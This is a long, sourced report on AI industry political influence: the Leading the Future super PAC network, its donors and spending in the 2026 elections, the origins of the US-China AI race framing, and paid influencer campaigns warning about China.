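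When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Vlasto was one of its two leaders and still a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). How he got the job is less certain. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported a belief among people in AI policy that Lehane had chosen him, and noted that neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied it, which is weak evidence that he did. Transformer's publisher has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, as Lapowsky's article discloses.

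Leading the Future's donors also overlap with Fairshake's. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million by April 2026. Their firm also gave Fairshake about $24 million for the 2026 elections. The investor Ron Conway supported Fairshake until August 2024, when he broke with it over its decision to oppose Brown, according to *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024). A year later he was among Leading the Future's supporters.

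It is harder to prove that one group copied another's methods. Lapowsky writes that the AI super PAC's founders modelled it on Fairshake, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also finds that AI donors are closely following the cryptocurrency industry's example. Both networks announced large sums long before an election, set up separate committees for each party, and had a related dark-money group. Leading the Future also attacked Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored an AI safety law, over immigration enforcement and his former job at the software company Palantir, even though a Palantir co-founder was among its donors. These attacks are weak evidence of copying, because attacking opponents on unrelated subjects is an old tactic. Some copying is still very likely, since Vlasto and Andreessen Horowitz were involved in both networks.

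Both networks also used China. Fairshake treated it as one of several popular subjects that could help a candidate win, and it had no connection with the laws Fairshake's donors wanted. Leading the Future made China part of the argument for its policies. In its launch announcement, the group promised to oppose measures that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

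## Where the AI race framing came from

American officials and executives had been warning about losing an AI race with China for about eight years before Leading the Future began doing so in August 2025. Many of them stood to gain from the argument, and Facebook paid for a national advertising campaign that used it without mentioning the company. But the race framing also came from sources that no American company had paid for, starting with the Chinese government.

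### China's plan and the American response

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council published a national plan for AI. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) and wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips. The council planned to regulate AI while racing to lead in it, with the first AI laws and a system for assessing AI's security due by 2025.

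Eric Schmidt, who had run Google and still worked for its parent company, Alphabet, described the plan to a defence think tank that November. "By 2025 they will be better than us," he said of China, according to the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). This went further than the plan, which promised leadership by 2025 only in some areas. Schmidt compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and the United States responded by creating NASA. He wanted more money for research and easier immigration for foreign computer scientists, and said openly that he wanted them to work for Google. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported that he disliked the term "arms race", partly because AI is much more than a weapon.

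Defence officials drew similar conclusions. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, told Breaking Defense (2017) that the government needed to respond at its highest levels, as it had after Sputnik. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. Officials had reason to worry about a rival's published plan without any company paying them to, but they also had interests of their own. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

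In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The release was strong evidence that Chinese developers were close behind, and it did not come from paid advocacy in Washington. It was much weaker evidence against regulation, because it did not show that Biden's order had slowed any American company.

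### Schmidt's commission

The year after his Sputnik speech, Schmidt gained an official platform for his ideas when the members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence chose him as chairman. Congress had created the commission to recommend how the government should develop and use AI. According to the commission's website, politicians from both parties had nominated its 15 members. The members included Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services and Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, as well as academics and a scientist from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that companies with seats on the commission regularly competed for defence contracts.

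Those affiliations were public, but Schmidt's investments were harder to discover. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. He made the first direct one five months after his appointment, in Beacon, a freight logistics start-up. People close to Schmidt said he had declared his investments to the government, but the filing was confidential. The commission's website described his career at Google and his philanthropy but did not mention the investments.

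CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied fully. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called the investments a conflict of interest that was "technically legal". Shaub said Schmidt could have avoided the problem by publishing his full disclosure report or by not investing in AI until he had left.

The commission delivered its final report in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States "must win" the AI competition with China. They recommended $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for making chips in the United States, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in later years. The commission also called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Most of this would help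 the AI industry, though the export controls would cost American equipment makers some sales.

The evidence that the commission influenced policy is unusually direct. Its staff drafted legislation as well as advice, and Congress passed some sections of those drafts word for word. Schmidt told an audience in September 2021 that the staff had prepared "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass". The defence bill for 2023 included $75 million specifically to carry out the commission's recommendations.

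It is much less clear that Schmidt's private investments affected the commission's recommendations. He had already called for a national effort on AI in 2017, and his comparison with President Eisenhower's interstate highways reappeared in the 2021 letter. The other commissioners also had to agree to the report, though several worked for companies that would benefit. The investments gave Schmidt a larger personal stake in a policy he already supported. Congress and the public should have been able to consider that when he asked for the money.

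Schmidt's family foundation also put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that fed into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese firm with many AI investments, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. The commission's final report later named Hillhouse as an example of the competition the West faced. The watchdog also obtained emails in which one of Schmidt's private employees asked commission staff to suggest people he could meet in China "in a personal capacity", which it argued may have broken ethics rules. But the investment does not support the idea that Schmidt exaggerated the Chinese threat for profit, since warnings that led to restrictions on Chinese AI could have reduced its value. The investment was also less than 0.1% of his fortune, which CNBC put at about $20 billion.

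The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that hired the commission's executive director and more than a dozen of its staff. Mac Thornberry, the congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission, joined its board of advisers. The project openly names Schmidt's foundation as its funder, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was still its chairman. In a December 2021 interview, Schmidt used China to argue against regulating AI: "Why don't we wait until something bad happens". Few of the commission's recommendations had depended on that argument, which was already central to a campaign funded by Facebook.

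### The American Edge Project

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first made the case under his own name. In 2018, when senators questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors". He also criticised Chinese internet companies in a 2019 speech at Georgetown University, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald.

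In late 2019 Facebook provided the first money for the American Edge Project, a dark-money group. Many people distrusted Facebook by then, and a person familiar with the planning later told reporters for The Washington Post's *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation* that "Facebook can't be the messenger." Common Dreams (2020) quotes another person who knew of the plans, who called the project a "fake grass-roots" effort and said it would argue that tough rules for large technology companies would help their Chinese competitors. According to a source in the Post's 2022 investigation, Facebook's Washington office also hoped to align itself with the Trump White House's growing distrust of China. Facebook had a commercial reason to bring up China too, since its rival TikTok had a Chinese owner.

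American Edge's tax returns show how heavily it depended on a few large gifts:

| Financial year | Main donation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 to October 2020 | $4 million | Facebook |
| November 2020 to October 2021 | $34 million | Facebook |
| 2021–22 | $47.5 million | Unknown |

The returns do not name the donors. A person who worked with the group told CNBC in 2023 that the first two gifts had come from Facebook. The only other contribution in the second year was $25,000. Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, said in 2022 that it had added other funders since Facebook's "seed grant", and some of the later money may have come from them.

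Kelly also pointed out that the group's website had named Facebook since its launch, so a reporter or congressional aide who looked up American Edge could find the connection. But none of its advertisements mentioned Facebook. In one series, Clayton Stanley, who ran an economic development organisation in Mississippi, told viewers that Washington's agenda threatened small businesses. Kelly said that American Edge had not paid Stanley. Stanley may well have believed what he said, but viewers would have taken him for a local businessman speaking on his own initiative.

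Other supporters did receive money. Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* found that American Edge gave eight of its 24 member organisations between $7,500 and $25,000 in 2020, and at least four more took money directly from Facebook. The president of the National Black Chamber of Commerce, which received $10,000, wrote newspaper articles about how much Black-owned businesses needed technology platforms. The Post found that some grantees had criticised regulation in regional newspapers without disclosing their grants.

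The largest grant went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, which published a report arguing that American power depended on a strong technology sector. The report named American Edge as its funder on the last page. Its author, Loren Thompson, told the Post that American Edge had helped decide the general content and changed some of the wording. His account is better evidence than the grants alone that money affected the message, though he called the group's involvement "modest".

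Tech Transparency Project has its own backers, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network. It names them, but its parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, does not publish a full list of donors. The project's main findings about American Edge come from tax returns and published advertisements that others can check.

American Edge's advertisements changed as the threat to Facebook grew. The first, in August 2020, praised technology for keeping Americans connected during the pandemic. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved a package of antitrust bills that would have made it harder for the largest platforms to buy other companies or favour their own products. American Edge immediately published a list of five ways the bills would help China. In August it launched a television advertisement, "Who Will Lead?", which claimed that the bills would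 "strengthen our adversaries" and showed the flags of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

American Edge spent more than $5 million on television and digital advertising in 2021 and more than $10 million on television in 2022. It also sponsored newsletters that congressional staff read. Almost none of the antitrust bills reached a vote in the full House or Senate. American Edge may have contributed to this, but nobody has identified a legislator whom its advertisements persuaded. Amazon, Apple and Google also opposed the bills, and Facebook alone spent more than $58 million on open federal lobbying between 2020 and early 2023.

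In 2024 American Edge used the same argument against AI rules. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* counted more than 150 advertisements on Facebook between February and June, which together cost between $150,000 and $190,000. One called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The advertisements urged people to write to Congress but did not specify which bills they opposed. Kelly replied that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the leader in technology, and that American Edge was informing people about the danger. Meta, Facebook's parent company, builds its own AI models and did not comment.

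### Companies that made the argument openly

Most companies that used race framing did so under their own names. In 2017 the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, has argued that "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, he bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Palantir and Scale AI both won large Pentagon contracts while making this case, including a $249 million deal for Scale AI in 2022.

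OpenAI has used the AI race argument for longer than most. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

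In March 2025 OpenAI sent the government its recommendations for the US AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. It also asked for looser copyright limits on training material, which would have saved it money and lawsuits even if China had no AI industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's recommendations alongside Google's comments, which also described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide.

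Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the race to argue for tighter export controls on chips, saying China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly, limit their rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined the democratic side. Anthropic would benefit from the chip controls because it competes with Chinese developers who need those chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, uses competition with China to argue against the controls.

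The race argument also spread through institutions concerned with AI's dangers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the think tank RAND helped shape the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips. Both institutions had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which criticises race framing, so it has funded people on both sides of this dispute.

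### Whether hidden money created the framing

American Edge is very unlikely to have created the race framing. Facebook founded the group more than two years after China published its plan, and after Schmidt, Zuckerberg and several defence officials had made the argument in public.

News coverage suggests that the idea is older still. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles and press releases published by US sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and 1,702 uses of the "AI Competition" frame, which describes AI development as a race or contest. As a share of AI coverage, the frame peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. In 2020, American Edge's first year of advertising, it appeared in 1.3% of articles about AI.

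The study counted stories in which "AI" appeared close to words such as "arms race", "rivalry" and "competition", including stories about companies competing with each other. The 2015 peak may therefore have had little to do with China. The data also end before American Edge's largest campaigns, so they don't measure how far its money spread the idea of an AI race.

Companies helped promote the competition frame from early on, but mostly in the open. About 30% of the uses that Imbrie and colleagues counted came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, services that companies pay to distribute their press releases. In an earlier CSET study of about 4,000 articles in three publications, the Americans who most often used the frame to call for action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

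Zuckerberg had also made the narrower claim, that regulating technology companies would help China, in his Senate testimony before American Edge existed. Facebook then paid to have it repeated by people audiences were more likely to trust. That is good evidence that hidden money amplified the argument. There may have been earlier secret funding, but nobody has produced evidence of it, and China's plan and the Pentagon's interest explain the framing's rise well enough without it.

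### Whether the race is real

An argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, published one of the more alarmed accounts of China's ambitions in 2024. It describes Chinese military work on drone swarms, processing data from undersea sensors and faster battlefield decisions. It also describes how police in Xinjiang use facial recognition and other AI tools to control the Uighur population. A government that uses AI in these ways would probably use better AI to do more of the same, so other countries have good reason not to fall behind. American companies also depend on chips from Taiwan. Schmidt and Work warned in 2021 that a single plant there, 110 miles from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips.

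The case for a race can hold even if China is not aiming for AGI today. In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually "wake up" to AGI's importance. If so, China's current plans would be a poor guide to what it might do once an American company came close to building it. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, so he now has a financial stake in the same prediction.

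Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes the idea that the United States and China are both racing to build AGI and that the winner will gain a lasting advantage. His Transformer article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that he co-wrote and sets out more of the evidence. China's main AI strategy, called AI+, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 refers only briefly to exploring "development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably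 require.

Spending also differs greatly between the US and China. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that says it wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Hudson Institute's own essay forecast that Chinese investment in generative AI would reach only about $13 billion by 2027.

This is strong evidence against a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, but weaker evidence about what Chinese leaders want. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, explains that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Export controls contribute to the chip shortage. China might therefore pursue AGI more aggressively if it could buy more chips, which is one of the arguments for keeping the controls.

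Even if the AI race is real, it does not follow that the United States should give up safety rules to win it. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, points out that the argument for doing so also assumes an American lead would last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that such a short-lived advantage is not worth a permanent loss of oversight. But a small gap also supports the case against safety rules, because the United States could then lose its lead after even a modest delay. Weighing these arguments requires evidence of how much a particular rule slows development.

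Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that talk of a race could help cause one. An anecdote offers some support for this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the group that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But the race has not ended all cooperation. In 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

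## Leading the Future: AI industry money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC network, promised at its launch to oppose policies that would help China overtake the United States in AI. Many of the advertisements it then paid for did not mention AI. Anyone could look up its main donors, but it was harder to find out how much money the network had, which companies made its advertisements and whether it spoke for OpenAI.

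### Donors, committees and totals

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million by Obsolete's count, and his wife, Anna, is also one of the largest donors. Smaller backers include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. Fairshake spokesman Josh Vlasto runs the network with Zac Moffatt, who heads the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that Targeted Victory also had close ties to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign in Washington.

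Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs. Think Big appeals to Democratic voters and American Mission to Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November 2026, including $20 million to each of them. Some money also went to state politics in Florida. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported a $3 million transfer to a committee there, and *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, said the network had funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor.

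The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The nonprofit had planned to spend at least $10 million. If it did, most of the money came later or from donors it does not have to name.

Published totals for the network vary widely because some count pledges, while others count money received, spent or still in the bank. At the end of June, for example, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* gave only the parent group's cash, just after the group had moved $20 million to Think Big and American Mission.

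| Date | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | Money announced at the launch | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Early 2026 | At least $50 million | Contributions to Leading the Future | Transformer |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | The network's own figure for everything it had raised | Axios |
| June 2026 | More than $75 million | Contributions to Leading the Future | Michigan Public |
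| June 2026 | $23.5 million | Spending on election races | Michigan Public |
| June 30, 2026 | $31.5 million | Cash held by the parent group alone | Axios |
| November 2026 | Just over $20 million | Cash left after the election | Stan |

The network announced $140 million in April, almost twice what Leading the Future had received by June. The difference could be pledges, or gifts to Build American AI that would not appear in any public filing.

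Koltai reports that the network had received $125 million and attributes this to FEC filings, but other figures make that hard to believe. If Leading the Future had received $125 million and paid out $52 million, it would have had about $73 million left. The Intercept found only $34 million in the whole network's accounts in late October, which suggests that contributions to the super PAC were below $90 million. Campaign Legal Center reported over $180 million in September, but that total included gifts to groups on both sides of the AI debate, including Anthropic's.

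### From a donor to a text message

Money that Andreessen gave in early 2026 would have passed through at least three accounts before it funded a message to voters. Leading the Future raised $25 million between January and March, all from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm. It sent $5 million to American Mission in the same quarter and $10 million in the next. In early June, American Mission (2026) reported paying Summit Ridge Media Group $220,616.55 for text messages about Kevin Hern, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, and for media production and placement.

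These accounts pool donors' money, so nobody can match a particular donation to a particular message. But the filings do connect the text messages to a small group of donors. An Oklahoma voter who knew where to look could have found those donors, although the name American Mission doesn't suggest an interest in AI.

In the other direction, the campaign can be traced only as far as Summit Ridge, whose listed address is a private mailbox in Reno, Nevada. The filing does not name the people who wrote the texts, the firm that sent them or the studio that produced the media.

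A month earlier, on May 5, Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC about this kind of arrangement. According to its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, Think Big and American Mission each reported paying almost all of its money to a single new company. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) put the payments at more than $10 million for the year so far. The two companies registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their addresses. Summit Ridge is probably the company American Mission paid, since its mailbox and wide range of services fit the description.

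By late October The Intercept had traced more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

The legal dispute depends on whether these companies do real work. Federal law doesn't normally make a committee list its suppliers' subcontractors. But Campaign Legal Center argues in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that a committee must name them if it uses a shell company to hide them. The group finds it "inconceivable" that such new and unknown companies could provide so many services themselves. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the companies' age, addresses and range of services, because their accounts are private. The FEC, which still lacked a quorum in early December, has not ruled.

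The complaint is about hidden suppliers, not hidden donors. Those suppliers could include paid creators, whose fees would appear in the public record only as a payment for "media".

### What the advertisements said

Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates. The published examples come from Google's public archive of political ads, which lists the committee behind each video. This let Koltai use election filings to trace ads with opposite messages to the same donors.

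In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI, and Koltai found that this was common. Committees in Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps to fund, also ran advertisements for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas that took opposite positions on Trump and didn't mention AI.

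The campaign also used television, mail and text messages, and these advertisements could leave out AI too. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on airtime for a Gober advertisement before the March primary. The advertisement did not refer explicitly to AI, though it praised Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Viewers heard a version of the race argument without learning that its funders wanted lighter regulation of AI. Gober won the nomination.

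The network's leaders were more open with reporters. In April 2026, Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios that rapid development and light regulation were crucial to the race against China. Like Fairshake, they seem to have thought that voters would care more about other subjects than about their donors' cause. The advertisements are therefore poor evidence that the network was spreading the race argument to the public on a large scale. Its nonprofit did more to spread it, partly by paying creators to warn about China.

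The network supported candidates from both parties but spent money opposing only Democrats. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending in her newsletter Citation Needed, counted $24.7 million in spending on races by the summer of 2026. The network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, and $8 million opposing Democrats. Almost all of that $8 million went to a single primary in New York.

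### The Alex Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a 35-year-old member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to disclose their safety measures and report safety incidents. He had joined the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in the middle of Manhattan in October 2025. The district is so heavily Democratic that whoever won the primary was likely to go to Congress.

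Lonsdale used the race argument directly against Bores. Common Dreams quotes Lonsdale describing him as a "random legislator" who wanted to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China". An early advertisement made the milder claim that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Other advertisements attacked Bores on subjects unrelated to AI.

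In its FEC complaint in May, Campaign Legal Center (2026) counted more than $2.4 million in advertisements against Bores. Common Dreams reported $5.7 million by June, and the final total was more than $8.1 million.

AI groups spent far more to elect Bores than to defeat him. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million in total, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million. Stan's figure may include nearly $2 million from another super PAC, set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

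Bores lost the nomination on June 23, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future had kept one critic out of Congress, but Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres.

Leading the Future's part in Bores's defeat is also doubtful. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin also noted that the network did not celebrate the result. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework for AI.

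Bores may well have gained attention from being the industry's main target, but Calvin's account leaves out the at least $13 million that AI groups spent to help him. His rise in the polls could be due as much to that money as to any backlash. Because both campaigns ran at the same time, the result cannot show what effect either would have had alone.

The attacks could also have served their purpose without deciding the race. White told NPR before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. To measure that effect, researchers would need to find politicians who dropped or weakened AI bills because they feared similar attacks. At least one state legislator, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, did not back down. He had resisted White House pressure to abandon an AI transparency bill,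 and he campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his state Senate race on the same day as the New York primary.

The two networks' policies were also closer than their ads against each other suggested. Both supported some rules for AI, including protections for children, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. They differed most, though not completely, over preemption. Leading the Future wanted a broad national standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic said the nonprofit it funded opposed freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards".

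### The retreat and the November results

After New York, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge compared election filings with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, eight days before the vote, and eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

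Rick Claypool, of the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. In April, advocacy organisations had written to a group of Democrats urging them to refuse the network's support, citing voters' worries about jobs, rising costs and harm to children. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

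Backlash probably explains some of the retreat, but the network also had ordinary reasons to spend early. In a safe district the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and a few million dollars can matter more there because fewer people vote in primaries. Those reasons don't fully explain why the network ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. It may have been saving the money as a warning to the next Congress, as Fairshake did after 2024.

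Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the day after the vote, gives a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million for the runoff and the general election. In North Carolina, Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout win a House primary. A rival group, Guardrails Alliance, spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost to the incumbent Democrat, Don Davis.

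Most Republicans in close races who had support from either side of the AI industry lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. This is weak evidence about the money's effect, because it was a bad year for Republicans. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress. South Carolina offers somewhat better evidence that a connection with AI could hurt a candidate, since Andrews made data centres part of her attack. Even there, nobody has separated voters' views on AI from their views on the Republican Party.

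White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted 12 competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election. Candidates supported by cryptocurrency or AI super PACs had lost nine of them. But cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, while all the AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 seats, so the combined losses mostly reflect the cryptocurrency industry's failure. The super PACs' undefeated record in safe seats is no better a guide to the AI network's power because, as White pointed out, their candidates were always going to win those races.

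### OpenAI's relation to the network

OpenAI has repeatedly said that Leading the Future is a separate organisation. In May 2026 a spokesperson told WIRED that the company had "not provided funding or any other support" to the super PAC or to Build American AI. In a statement published in June and quoted in Obsolete, OpenAI acknowledged the Brockmans' support but described it as personal. The company said it did not direct the network or "have visibility into their operations".

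Brockman's gifts are consistent with that statement, because an executive can spend his own money. But he has not kept them entirely separate from his job, since he told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. He also gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC in 2025.

WIRED also reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane said he had not given the network any feedback since its launch. If he still advises it informally, as Lapowsky's profile suggested, OpenAI's claim to have no visibility would be hard to defend. His early role alone does not show that the company controls the network now.

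The interests of OpenAI and the network's donors overlapped. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that the company's policy team and Leading the Future had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". OpenAI could have agreed with the group about preempting state AI laws but disagreed about other rules.

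Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, said that congressional offices routinely described the network's positions as what "OpenAI wants", because OpenAI executives funded it. The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer said that executives' personal donations let a company "have it both ways", disowning the spending or taking credit for it, whichever is more useful. If Kasten is right, OpenAI may gain influence from the network without giving it any money or instructions.

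Obsolete goes further and argues that OpenAI's leaders are using the network to distance the company from tactics its employees would dislike. That motive is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. The most direct challenge to OpenAI's denial came in June, when Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, texted a Transformer reporter and referred to OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI again denied being one. Leamer was in a position to know, but he may have used the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. A list of Build American AI's donors could settle the question, but the law does not require the group to publish one.

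## Build American AI: creators paid to warn about China

In the spring of 2026, Build American AI paid parenting and lifestyle creators to promote American AI on social media, then began offering creators money to warn about China. The public found out because SM4, the influencer marketing agency running the campaign, made the offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers the political use of influencers. Lorenz wrote about it in WIRED that May. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reprints long passages of her article.

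### From American AI to China

The campaign started mildly. In early April Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, published an Instagram video about how AI helped her stay organised. She said in the voice-over that AI was changing everything and that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Around the same time Uche Madson, a Virginia creator with 412,000 Instagram followers, called for investment in American AI "so America leads the way in AI innovation and job creation".

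By the time SM4 approached Lorenz, its client, Build American AI, wanted a sharper message. An SM4 staffer described it as "a push to mention China and America and why beating China is so important". One deal offered $5,000 for a single TikTok video. Build American AI supplied sample text that began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". The speaker would then warn that China, if it won, could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and would end by declaring support for "Team USA!!!"

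Some creators who received this script may have worried about China for years, but they had not "just learned" about the race. Anyone paid to read that line would have been presenting the sponsor's words as a personal discovery.

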